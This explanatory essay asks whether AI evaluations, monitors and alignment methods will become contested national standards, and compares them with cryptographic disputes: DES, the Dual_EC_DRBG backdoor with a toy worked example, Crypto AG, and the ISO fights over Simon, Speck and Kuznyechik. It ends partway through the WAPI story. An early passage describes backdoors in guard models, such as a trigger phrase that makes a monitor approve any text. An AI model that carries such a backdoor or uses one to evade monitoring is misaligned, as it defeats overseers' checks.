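# Will AI safety tools become contested national standards, as cryptography did?

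## The tools, the institutions and what would count as a national split

AI safety tools are the tests, monitoring software and training methods that developers and governments use to find out what an AI system can do and to keep its behaviour within limits. Many of the best-known ones come from a few companies and public bodies in the United States and Britain. Other states may accept these tools or insist on their own, and several already require their own encryption standards. Governments have long distrusted each other's encryption standards, sometimes with good reason, as with the American random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. More governments now want to judge AI systems for themselves. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, observes that they are unwilling to take developers at their word or to rely on secret American assessments. Germany,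 Brazil, Israel and China have all founded AI safety institutes since 2024. Granados Hernández warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping tests if every government develops competing standards.

### Evaluations, monitors and alignment techniques

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, with a stated way of scoring. For example, a tester might give a chatbot two hundred questions from a pharmacy exam and count the right answers. Governments care more about dangerous abilities. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a call for comments issued by NIST, the US standards agency, concerns tests of "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from a model's help. ("SI" is the US government's new term for AI.) In a typical uplift study, one group of novices attempts a laboratory task with a model, another attempts it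 with only a search engine, and the researchers compare how far each group gets.

Many evaluations consist of running a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that lets anyone compare models. In others, experts probe the model for days and grade what they find against a written scale.

An evaluator needs access to the model, and the depth of that access limits what the test can find. The deepest access is having the model's weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions) that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. Whoever has the weights can run, alter and test the model without asking permission. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. NIST lists a US government assessment of GLM-5.2 among its recent work. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading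 models private, so an outsider needs the company's consent to test one before release. Even the US government mostly relies on developers' consent. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the order that President Trump signed in June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days with a model before its release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days.

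A monitor is software, often an AI model, that watches another system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags or blocks some of them. A bank might use one to check its customer chatbot's replies before they are sent and hold back any that contain another customer's account number. A guard model is a monitor trained to sort text into allowed and disallowed. Monitors need live access to the messages, files or commands that pass through the system they watch. An evaluator may finish in a few weeks, but a monitor stays in place for as long as the system runs. If a foreign company hosts the monitor, the data it checks also goes abroad.

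An alignment technique is a training method meant to make a model act on intended aims and rules. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they preferred. A homework helper trained this way might learn to explain a sum instead of just giving the result. The method needs training data (here, the comparisons) and control of the weights, since training changes them. It also needs an alignment target, the values or rules that the developer wants to instil. Developers can easily use the same method with different targets. A company in Beijing and a company in San Francisco could run identical training code and end up with models that answer a question about Taiwan quite differently.

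Any of these tools could in principle contain a backdoor, a hidden feature that gives anyone who knows about it access or control the user did not agree to. This might be a secret password in ordinary software, or an odd phrase that makes a guard model approve any text containing it. Nobody can find such a phrase by reading the model's weights the way a programmer reads code.

### Standards, and how they come to bind

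A technical standard is a published document that specifies how to make, measure or name something, such as the dimensions of a plug or the steps of a cipher. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy paper, includes the International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) definition of a standard as "a formula that describes the best way of doing something". The paper sorts standards by purpose: terminology, management processes, measurement, product testing and performance, and the interfaces between systems. Evaluations fall under measurement and testing, where few AI standards existed in 2024 because the standards bodies had started with terminology and were only beginning to work on management processes.

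A safety tool becomes a standard when a recognised body publishes it as the agreed method, so even a benchmark that every laboratory runs may not be a standard.

Most standards are voluntary, but they can become binding in practice, mainly through law or procurement. Legislators or regulators can cite a standard, which makes compliance with it a duty or the easiest way to meet one. The European Union's AI Act works like this. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write the technical detail, and once the EU has formally cited a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A government can also make a test compulsory for its suppliers, without passing a statute, by buying only products that have passed it. The United States has a way to do this, as NIST reports an agreement between its AI testing centre and the General Services Administration,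 the federal purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation during procurement.

A national standards body can write and revise its standards as it likes. International standards come mainly from ISO and its sister organisation, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both are private institutions in which national delegations have equal votes, and their joint subcommittee on AI is called SC 42. An ISO/IEC standard therefore belongs formally to no single country, although some delegation will have proposed it. This process is slower than setting a national standard. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* explains that the two organisations wait for proposals from members instead of setting an agenda, typically revise a standard every five years, and keep most of their texts behind a paywall. The International Telecommunication Union, a United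 Nations agency, also works on AI standards, but critics say that its lax procedures let in politically motivated proposals, and some large American companies have dropped out.

The same paper suggests using different forums for different tasks: like-minded states should set safety thresholds among themselves, the United States and China could agree on plans for responding to incidents, and the widest membership should share methods for looking inside models. On that view, some division is sensible from the start, for reasons unrelated to suspicion.

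### The bodies that write and run the tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, publishes guidelines and standards on subjects ranging from weights and measures to encryption. It also houses the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI.

That centre, originally the US AI Safety Institute, has had three names. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing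 agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISI remains the more familiar name, and most of the centre's published assessments carry it.

The change is in vocabulary. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that "super intelligence" in the order covers whatever US law already defines as AI. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. In an American document from late 2026, "SI systems" therefore means ordinary AI systems and does not imply machines cleverer than people. The centre's list of tasks is also almost unchanged from June 2025, except that "SI" replaces "AI".

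According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It examines "adversary" systems for backdoors and malign foreign influence. It is also to work with NIST staff to ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards". A foreign official would see one office that both measures AI models and promotes American interests in how the world measures them. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a presentation from March, also lists shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI among the centre's focus areas.

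CAISI's independence is in doubt at home too. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become the centre's informal supervisor (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think that closeness to the president might bring it money and standing. The centre has $10 million a year and no permanent head. According to the report, it had also stopped publishing its research, though NIST issued the draft guidance on uplift later that month.

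Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release, studies ways of making them safer, and gives away much of its test software, including a framework called Inspect. It cannot impose its conclusions on companies or governments. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security". In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime. The government has since moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, so both countries have now brought their testers closer to the head of government. The institute's interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

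The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American equivalent of GCHQ. It intercepts foreign communications and also protects the US government's most sensitive ones, so the same agency has reasons both to break ciphers and to strengthen them. In China the central body is TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity and AI safety standards.

### Recognising a contested standard

A contested national standard is a tool that states require in a domestic version, or refuse in a foreign one, because of who made it. The last five words carry most of the weight. Britain and the United States each have a testing institute, and the two have run joint tests, so separate institutions do not amount to a split. Nor does a national label, since standards bodies often adopt an ISO/IEC text unchanged and give it a local number. Four things would be better evidence, and an outsider can look for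 each of them:

1. A state mandates its own version. A law, licence or purchasing rule demands the domestic test, monitor or method, and no foreign equivalent will do.
2. A state excludes a foreign version on security grounds. The exclusion has to cover the safety tool itself, since a ban on a foreign chatbot says little about the tests that the chatbot passed.
3. An international body rejects a proposal because of its author. Delegates rarely admit to this, so the evidence has to come from records of the debate, or from the same text succeeding under another sponsor.
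4. Results from one country are not accepted in another, and developers have to repeat the test. The opposite arrangement is mutual recognition, an agreement by which one state accepts test results or certificates issued in another.

None of these signs is conclusive alone. A state may mandate a domestic tool to help domestic firms but cite security because it sounds better. The fourth sign can also mislead where no law requires a test, because then there is no foreign result to accept or refuse.

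Real distrust comes from two fears. The first is that the maker may have hidden a backdoor in the tool or chosen a design detail whose weakness only the maker knows. The US government provokes this fear in others but also has it, which is why CAISI looks for backdoors in Chinese models. Inspection can ease this fear to the extent that it can detect such features.

The second fear is of being cut off. A tool may be trustworthy, but its owner can withdraw it, stop updating it, or withhold the model it is supposed to test. CEPA reports that when Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, UK AISI was the only non-American body with access to judge its safety. Within a week, UK AISI published a warning that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. Other governments could read the warning but could not run the test themselves. Being able to inspect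 the testing tools would not have helped them. Anyone can download and examine Inspect for free, for example, but it still needs a model to test.

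## How hidden design choices cost cryptographic standards their trust

The fear that an encryption standard has a weakness known only to its maker goes back to the first public one, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977.

### DES and its two unexplained changes

IBM designed DES in the early 1970s, after a bank asked for a way to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. A thief who tapped an unprotected line could record the message that made a machine pay out and replay it until the machine was empty. IBM submitted the cipher to the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, and the NSA gave IBM technical advice.

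DES encrypts text in blocks of 64 bits (0s and 1s), using a secret key to scramble each block in sixteen rounds. In each round, the cipher combines bits of the key with half of the block and feeds the result through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, which each turn six bits into four. Without the S-boxes, an attacker could undo the cipher with simple algebra, so its strength depends on what the tables contain.

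DES, the published standard, had a shorter key than Lucifer, IBM's earlier cipher, and its S-boxes had new contents. Steven Lipner, a security engineer at Microsoft, recalls the reaction in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology that includes assessments by outside experts. Critics saw that the shorter key made DES weaker, and they suspected that the new S-boxes had weakened it further.

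The critics were wrong about the tables, known as S-boxes. Coppersmith, who had helped design them at IBM, finally explained the design in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). The S-boxes were meant to resist an attack now called differential cryptanalysis, which the IBM team knew about by 1974. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a few known bits. The machine combines both messages with the same key bits, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares the results. For example, if the messages have a 1 and a 0 in some position and the key bit there is 1, the machine flips both and they still differ. The attacker therefore knows what difference enters an S-box without knowing the key. If that difference usually produces the same output difference, the attacker can trace a likely path through all sixteen rounds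 and work out parts of the key.

IBM chose tables that make such paths unlikely. For any given input difference there are 32 possible pairs of inputs, and IBM allowed no more than eight of them to produce the same output difference. An attacker's guess is therefore right at most a quarter of the time at each S-box on the path, and the probabilities for each S-box are multiplied together. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who developed the attack independently and published it in the early 1990s, estimated that breaking DES this way would take about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

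IBM kept its design rules secret after discussions with the NSA. Publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. Coppersmith had an obvious interest in defending the design, but anyone can check the published tables against the rules, and outsiders had already worked out several of the rules. Lipner adds that, despite its 128-bit key, Lucifer with its original tables would have had much less than 56 bits of real strength against someone who knew the attack.

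The short key, however, was a weakness. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and an attacker can try them all. A machine that tested a billion keys a second would finish in a little over two years, but would need more than 500 years for a 64-bit key. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who also wrote for the 2014 review, says that the initial proposal had 64 bits and that the NSA advocated the cut. He knows of no technical justification for it, since the longer key would have been just as fast. But Lipner notes that a shorter key made the cipher easier to build into the chips of the time. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the same panel, estimates that 56 bits were adequate only until 1977, the year DES became a standard.

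So the NSA had been involved in two unexplained changes to DES, one that made it stronger and one that made it weaker. In 1977, an outsider could see how long the key was but could not tell whether the new tables strengthened or weakened the cipher.

The US government gave outsiders more cause for suspicion in the early 1990s, when it promoted "escrowed encryption" for telephones. Two government agencies would each hold part of a master key, and could combine the parts to decrypt a call if a court ordered a wiretap. The government announced this access publicly, but when NIST published a standard for the scheme, the cipher remained classified. Companies and some members of Congress fought the scheme, and it had disappeared by the early 2000s.

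### Predicting the output of Dual_EC_DRBG

The NSA supplied Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that very probably contains a backdoor. Encryption requires keys that nobody can guess, and computers produce them by stretching a small amount of physical randomness into a long stream of numbers. The generator computes each output from a secret number, called its state, and then replaces the state with a new one. Some outputs become secret keys, but others are sent unencrypted, for instance when a browser and a website begin a secure connection. An attacker who could work out the state from a public output could predict the keys that follow.

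Dual_EC_DRBG uses two public constants, P and Q. A toy version with small whole numbers shows how they can hide a backdoor. In this version, the result of every calculation is replaced by its remainder after division by 23.

1. The designer publishes Q = 5 and P = 10 but keeps quiet about d = 3, the number that links them. (5³ is 125, which leaves 10.)
2. A user's generator has the secret state 7. It computes its output from Q: 5⁷ leaves 17. The user sends 17 in the open.
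3. The generator computes its next state from P: 10⁷ leaves 14. The 14 stays secret.
4. An attacker who knows d sees the 17 and computes 17³, which also leaves 14. The attacker now has the secret state and can predict the next output: 5¹⁴ leaves 13.

This works because the order of the exponents does not matter. The 17 came from 5⁷, so cubing it gives (5⁷)³, which equals (5³)⁷, or 10⁷. The generator computes 10⁷ to get its next state, so the attacker gets that state without learning the old one, 7. Someone who lacks d must find which power of 5 leaves 10. That takes three tries here, but nobody knows a practical way to do it with numbers as large as those in actual use.

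The real scheme uses points (x, y) on an elliptic curve, which has an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Adding two points by a set rule gives a third, and sP means the sum of s copies of P. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes the attack in this notation. When the state is s, the output is the x-coordinate of sQ and the next state is the x-coordinate of sP. If P = dQ, an attacker who knows d and sees the output can recover the point sQ from the curve equation and multiply it by d. This gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, whose x-coordinate is the next state.

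The generator drops the first 16 bits of each 256-bit output, which complicates the attack. In the toy version, suppose the user reveals only the last digit of 17. The attacker sees a 7, so the full output could be 7 or 17. Cubing 7 leaves a remainder of 21, which would make the next output 14, while cubing 17 leaves 14, which would make it 13. When the user then reveals a 3, the attacker knows the first output was 17.

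Sixteen missing bits leave 2¹⁶, or 65,536, candidates. *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, by Shumow and Ferguson of Microsoft, explained how to sort through them. The attacker can discard about half immediately because no point on the curve has their x-coordinates. Multiplying each remaining point by the secret number d gives about 32,000 possible states, and the attacker compares the output each would produce with the next two bytes of actual output. Shumow and Ferguson tried this with a Q they had made themselves, so they knew d. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. They suggested dropping half of the bits instead of 16, which would leave about 2¹²⁸ candidates, far too many for any computer to try.

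The attack also works on real software. In 2014 a team that included Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen tested it on several programs that secure web connections. Nobody outside the NSA is known to have the d for the official constants, so the team substituted its own constants. With 16 processors, it broke a connection secured by one version of BSAFE, a software library from the company RSA Security, in under three seconds. Breaking a connection took about an hour with another version and between one and three hours with Microsoft's library.

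### Early warnings and a late withdrawal

Dual_EC_DRBG became an international standard before it became an American one. In 2003 an ISO committee was well advanced on a random-number standard that did not include it, and 19 of the 24 countries voting approved the draft. Only the United States objected to the whole document, and it offered a 153-page replacement that included the NSA's Dual_EC_DRBG and its points P and Q. ISO published a standard that included the algorithm in 2005, and NIST followed in June 2006. As far as Bernstein and colleagues could establish, no document published at the time named the NSA as the source.

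Some of the people who drafted the American text had doubts early on. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked a colleague in industry where Q came from. The colleague replied that Q was essentially the public half of a key pair, which meant somebody could hold the private half. Q could have been generated openly instead, but the NSA had rejected that and told the colleague not to discuss it in public. Kelsey later wrote that he had not understood why this mattered.

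By 2005 the drafting committee knew a backdoor was possible. The NSA said it had generated the constants in a "secure, classified way" and wanted to keep them so that existing devices could pass government certification. NIST added an appendix on how users could generate their own constants but recommended against doing so, and its certification rules still required the NSA's constants.

In 2006 two academic papers pointed out separately that the generator's output was slightly biased, which should have disqualified the generator. Dropping more bits was the obvious repair and would also have closed the backdoor. According to Felten, the NSA said the repair was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

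A revision in March 2007 made the standard easier to attack. Users could mix extra data, such as the time of day, into the state, and in the 2006 version this often broke the link between an output and the next state. The revision added a step that restored the link. The step's official purpose was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the state, but Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler way to do that without helping an attacker.

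Shumow and Ferguson made the danger public at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They said that they were not accusing NIST of planting anything and did not know whether the designer had the secret number. NIST replied to a critical article by the security writer Bruce Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone had the number, and it kept the algorithm. Most cryptographers assumed that nobody would use it after that. Lange admits in *Comments on NISTIR 7977* to taking the silence that followed as a sign that someone had dealt with the problem. But dozens of commercial products offered the algorithm, and it was the default in BSAFE. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make it the default.

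On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and to influence standards. Within days, six years after the public warning, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2014 it removed the algorithm from its draft standard.

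Intent is still hard to prove. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *The strange story of “Extended Random”* that there is never really absolute proof in such cases, because a stupid mistake could usually explain the evidence too. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted the generator for its own use and had expected everyone else to avoid something so slow. He also said the agency had been happy for others to choose different constants. His account is hard to reconcile with the certification rule or with the payment to RSA Security. Felten thinks a backdoor is "highly likely", which seems about right.

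The experts disagreed less about NIST's role. Felten believes that NIST acted in good faith but deferred to the NSA, partly because none of its staff specialised in elliptic curves. Preneel calls NIST negligent and says the evidence was insufficient to settle whether it was complicit. One NIST official told the panel that the agency had asked whether it believed there was a backdoor, when it should have asked whether to publish an algorithm that could have one. Felten argues that including the algorithm would have been a mistake even if the NSA had been honest, because the possibility of a backdoor was enough to put people off using the standard.

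NIST then rewrote its procedures. Under the new rules (NIST, 2016), it names any agency that designed an algorithm, publicly answers comments from the public, and requires new specifications to state where their constants came from. US law still requires NIST to consult the NSA. NIST also promised to review the rules every five years, though its document history lists no edition after March 2016. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, doubted that new procedures alone would prevent a repeat, and put more hope in independent expertise and a different relationship with the NSA.

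### Crypto AG, a compromised supplier

A government can also lose its secrets through the company that sells it the equipment. Crypto AG, a Swiss firm, was one of the world's leading makers of encryption machines. According to Crypto Museum, which contributed to the investigation that exposed the affair, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, each owned half of the firm from 12 June 1970. The CIA was the sole owner from 30 June 1994. The public learned of this in February 2020 from the *Washington Post* (Miller, 2020, *‘The intelligence coup of the century’*), the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television.

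Because the two agencies owned the firm, they controlled the algorithms in its machines, which gave them a way to read what customers encrypted. According to the CIA's internal history, quoted in a *Washington Post* story that the Daily Herald reprinted, foreign governments were "paying good money" to the United States and West Germany for the arrangement.

Buyers could not judge the security of these machines by the maker's nationality. A government that bought Swiss machines to avoid American ones would still have sent its money and secrets to the CIA. A better public standard would not have helped either, because the weakness was in the product. To avoid it, a customer would have had to build its own machine, or take the Swiss one apart and analyse the cipher with enough expertise to recognise a subtle flaw.

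The NSA both supplied a weak standard and paid RSA Security to make it the default.

### Constants with a published derivation

Cryptographers' most direct response to unexplained constants is to publish the procedure for generating them. The designer starts from a number that nobody could have picked for its effect, such as the digits of π or the result of a public draw. The designer then puts it through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number and is impractical to reverse. Anyone can repeat the calculation and check that it gives the constant in the standard.

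This would have worked very well for Dual_EC_DRBG. The hash gives a candidate x-coordinate for Q, and if the curve has no such point, the designer changes the input slightly and tries again. The designer gets a valid Q but not d, and would have to solve the same infeasible problem as everyone else to find it. Trying thousands of different inputs would not help. Kelsey notes that NIST's standards already contained a method for choosing the constants that proves nobody has the secret, but that it seems never to have been used.

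The method is less convincing when a weakness might affect a whole class of constants. NIST recommends fifteen elliptic curves for digital signatures. The NSA used a published procedure to derive them from starting numbers, or seeds, but never explained the seeds. Felten argues that if the NSA secretly knew how to break one curve in a million, it could have tried about a million seeds, kept one that led to a breakable curve, and published a derivation that anyone could verify. There is no evidence that it did this, and Preneel reports that most experts think the curves are sound.

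Even a well-known starting number leaves the designer some freedom. A designer who can choose among 20 well-known numbers, ten hash functions and 50 ways of formatting the input has 10,000 combinations, any of which would look innocent on its own. *Standardization for the black hat* (Bernstein, 2016), a set of slides written from a saboteur's point of view, cites a mock white paper on "how to manipulate curve standards".

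A derivation also explains only a standard's constants, not the rest of its design. Dual_EC_DRBG would still have been slow and biased if its constant Q had been generated honestly. The method suits standards with few constants to explain, whereas a guard model has millions or billions of weights, which come from training rather than a short formula.

### Open competitions and AES

The other remedy is to let rivals attack each other's designs in public. In 1997 NIST invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a successor to DES. It accepted fifteen designs in 1998 and narrowed them to five a year later. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and in 2001 it published the cipher as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), with keys of at least 128 bits.

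Every team in a cipher competition gains by breaking a rival's design, so the designs get far more hostile attention than a draft that NIST posts for comment. Under the procedure NIST now describes, entrants and other researchers present their attacks at a conference in each round. NIST then publishes its reasons for keeping some designs and dropping others, and usually about five remain in the last round. The winners give up their patent claims so that anyone can use the cipher for free. The winning AES design came from neither the NSA nor an American company, which also made it much harder to suspect a planted weakness. The NSA later approved AES for top secret information.

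A cipher that wins a competition has withstood public attempts by many capable people to break it. But those people know only what academics know, and their failure doesn't prove that the cipher is unbreakable. IBM and the NSA understood differential cryptanalysis more than a decade before anyone published it. An agency with a similar lead today could know of a flaw in the winning cipher and keep quiet, or know of flaws in several entries and lobby for one of those. Publishing the reasons for each decision makes such lobbying harder to hide, but NIST still makes the final choice.

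Competitions are also slow and expensive, so NIST keeps them for its most important algorithms. It later ran another for a hash function, SHA-3. For other algorithms, it relies on public review, and it promised the same for anything the NSA designs, such as the ciphers Simon and Speck. That review depends on volunteers having time to read the drafts. Preneel points out that NIST had published so many cryptographic documents in the previous fifteen years that most researchers could not keep up.

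## Where cryptography split along national lines and where it did not

NIST left the first public test of Simon and Speck to other bodies. Ashur and Luykx quote Kelsey in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck* as saying in 2015 that NIST would encourage the NSA to take such designs to conferences and standards organisations. The NSA had already taken Simon and Speck to ISO in October 2014, and the argument there lasted three and a half years.

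### Simon and Speck

Simon and Speck, which the NSA published in 2013, are families of block ciphers, like DES and AES. They need very little computing power, so they suit cheap sensors and radio tags. According to iTnews' *NSA backs down in encryption row*, the agency wanted companies that sell to the US government to use them, and thought a global standard would make that more likely. ISO approval also makes it harder for a country to defend a ban on products that contain a foreign cipher, because World Trade Organization agreements urge regulators to base their rules on international standards.

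Germany and Norway objected in the first round of comments, while Russia joined the United States in support. Japanese experts also had early reservations. At a meeting in Jaipur in October 2015, NSA officials questioned the critics' expertise. Afterwards, the German delegate Christian Wenzel-Benner wrote to dozens of cryptographers that all seven German experts were "very concerned". He asked how anyone could expect companies to use algorithms from a source that had compromised ISO standards only a few years before, referring to Dual_EC_DRBG. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, told Reuters that he didn't trust the designers.

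The critics wanted a design rationale, a document in which a cipher's designer explains each choice and lists the attacks the cipher should resist. The NSA had published the ciphers without one and said it could not release its internal analysis. Two of the designers were also editing the draft standard, so they wrote the official replies to complaints about their own work.

One complaint concerned the number of rounds. Attackers measure their progress by how many of a cipher's rounds they can undo, and the remaining rounds are the security margin. The smallest version of Speck has 22 rounds, so if the best attack reaches 18 of them, the margin is four rounds, or 18%. In 2017 the NSA finally handed out an explanation that put the margins at around 30% on average and never below 25%. Delegates calculated lower margins from the document's own figures. Nearly every version of Simon fell below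 30%, one as low as 12.5%, and no version of Speck had more than about 18%. The NSA replied that the delegates had treated a very cautious upper bound as an exact value, and it halved that estimate in a revised text.

The NSA conceded more on block size. Small blocks are risky however good the cipher is, because encrypted blocks eventually start to repeat, and each repeat reveals something about the text. An eavesdropper can expect a repeat after roughly four billion 64-bit blocks, or 34 gigabytes, which a busy connection carries in an hour or so. With 128-bit blocks, it takes about 300 billion gigabytes. The NSA dropped the 48-bit versions in October 2016 and everything else below 128 bits in April 2017, at a meeting in Hamilton, New Zealand. The dropped versions were the lightest, and lightness was the main reason for having the ciphers. Curtis Dukes, who had led the NSA's defensive division,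 told Reuters that there were legitimate questions about whether anyone needed the ciphers.

Before the Hamilton meeting, countries had voted 15 to 8 in favour, one vote short of the two-thirds needed. After the concessions they voted 15 to 7, just enough to pass, with Germany, Japan and Israel still opposed. At the next meeting, in Berlin, delegates asked whether the NSA had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics published later, and whether it knew of any others. The NSA's editors refused to answer. A third vote, 14 to 8, again fell short. In April 2018, in Wuhan, eight of the sixteen countries present voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained.

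The ballots probably understate the doubts. Ashur and Luykx, who took part in the talks, say that a country counted as approving unless somebody persuaded it otherwise, so opponents had to approach delegations one by one. Many delegations had no expert who could judge a cipher.

The ciphers may well be secure. Schneier (2018), in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, doubted that they had backdoors. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported them because nobody had broken them, though he conceded that trust in US government participants was "now non-existent". The ciphers' simplicity also leaves few places to hide a backdoor. Simon, for example, has no S-boxes and consists of a few elementary operations on bits. However, even without planting a backdoor, the NSA might have known of an attack that academics had not found, as it did with DES. The two unanswered questions in Berlin were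 about this possibility. The working group said that it based its decision on the designers' refusal to disclose more, not on a judgment of the ciphers' security.

ISO nevertheless has standards for both ciphers. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* reports that ISO published separate standards for using Simon and Speck in radio tags in November 2018, seven months after the Wuhan vote. A different subcommittee, which deals with automatic identification, produced them. ISO issued a second edition of the Speck standard in March 2026 (ISO, 2026) and has also issued one for Simon. Both still include the 64-bit and 96-bit blocks that the cryptographers had forced out of the other standard.

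### Russia's unexplained S-box

Some of the same critics were also worried about a Russian cipher. In *A Statement on Standardization* (March 2017), Dunkelman, Luykx and Perrin asked cryptographers to declare that intelligence agencies "with a history of subversion" were harming standards bodies. They listed Simon, Speck and Kuznyechik, three ciphers then before ISO, and attributed Kuznyechik to the FSB, Russia's security service.

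Russia adopted the hash function Streebog in 2012 and the block cipher Kuznyechik in 2015. Both use the same S-box, a table that replaces each of the 256 possible bytes with another. In *A Memo on Kuznyechik S-Box*, Shishkin and Marshalko (2018) told ISO that the designers had found the table in 2007 by a pseudo-random search. They said the designers had looked for five properties, including resistance to differential cryptanalysis, and had built in no secret structure.

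Léo Perrin, a French cryptographer, found one anyway. Perrin's *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* showed that the table belongs to a small family that a simple formula can generate. Of the roughly 2¹⁶⁸⁴ ways to arrange 256 bytes in such a table, only about 2⁸³ fit the formula. Perrin's *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* compares the odds of hitting one by chance to winning the French lottery 66 times in a row. Perrin concluded that the structure was deliberate.

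Nobody has shown that it is a backdoor. The formula uses multiplication to sort the 255 non-zero inputs into 17 groups of 15, and sends nearly every group to a set of outputs defined by addition. Arnaud Bannier had proved that one type of backdoor needs an S-box with the addition pattern in both its inputs and its outputs, but the Russian S-box has it only in its outputs. Perrin found no attack, but advised against standardising the algorithms until the designers explained how they had made them. *Extended Differential Cryptanalysis of Kuznyechik* (2025) traced some unusual statistical properties of the S-box to the same structure. The structure follows a different rule for multiplying bytes from the one the cipher uses, so the pattern doesn't carry over directly.

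ISO's working group discussed the matter in Tel Aviv in April 2019. *Meeting Report for the Discussion on Kuznyechik and Streebog* (Yoshida and Hammell, 2019) records that ten countries asked for an explanation or backed those who did. The Japanese delegate recalled that the clause describing the S-box had been empty in the 2017 draft, and that the editor had blamed the conversion to PDF. Vasily Shishkin, for Russia, replied that the research contained no attack and that it would be "dumb" to put a weakness into an algorithm that protects Russia's own classified information. Lange answered that the United States had also recommended Dual_EC_DRBG for government use.

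Rerunning the search to see what sort of tables it produced would have been the obvious way to settle the question, but Dunkelman reports in *Adventures in Cryptographic Standardization* that the Russians said they had lost the code. They also complained of bias against Russia. The group studied the S-box for six months and cancelled the Kuznyechik project in Paris in October 2019.

Streebog fared better because it entered ISO's hash standard in October 2018, two months before Perrin published the formula. ISO had not asked for a full design rationale. TC 26, the Russian committee behind both algorithms, still lists Streebog and a Russian signature scheme among its ISO entries, but not Kuznyechik. In Tel Aviv, the French delegate had pointed out that the group had no procedure for quarantining a suspect algorithm.

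The same project included a Chinese cipher, SM4. Dunkelman says the Chinese delegation supplied all its design documents without being asked, and SM4 became part of the standard in June 2021 (ISO/IEC, 2021). In just over three years, the working group rejected an American cipher family and a Russian cipher and accepted a Chinese one. Delegates asked such hard questions because they distrusted the designers, but the designers' willingness to answer explains the results far better than that distrust does.

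### China's path from WAPI to the SM algorithms

China had lost a vote at ISO because of secrecy twelve years before the NSA did. In late 2003 the Chinese government announced that from June 2004 all wireless network equipment sold in China would have to use a domestic security protocol, WAPI. Like the security layer of Wi-Fi, WAPI verifies the identities of a device and a network, then encrypts the traffic between them. China had a fair technical argument, since Wi-Fi's original encryption was badly broken. But only eleven Chinese companies had access to WAPI's secret algorithm, and foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of them.

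American companies, led by Intel, fought the rule. USTR, the US government's trade office, recorded in 2004 that China had agreed to suspend the rule indefinitely and to revise WAPI in response to comments from Chinese and foreign firms.

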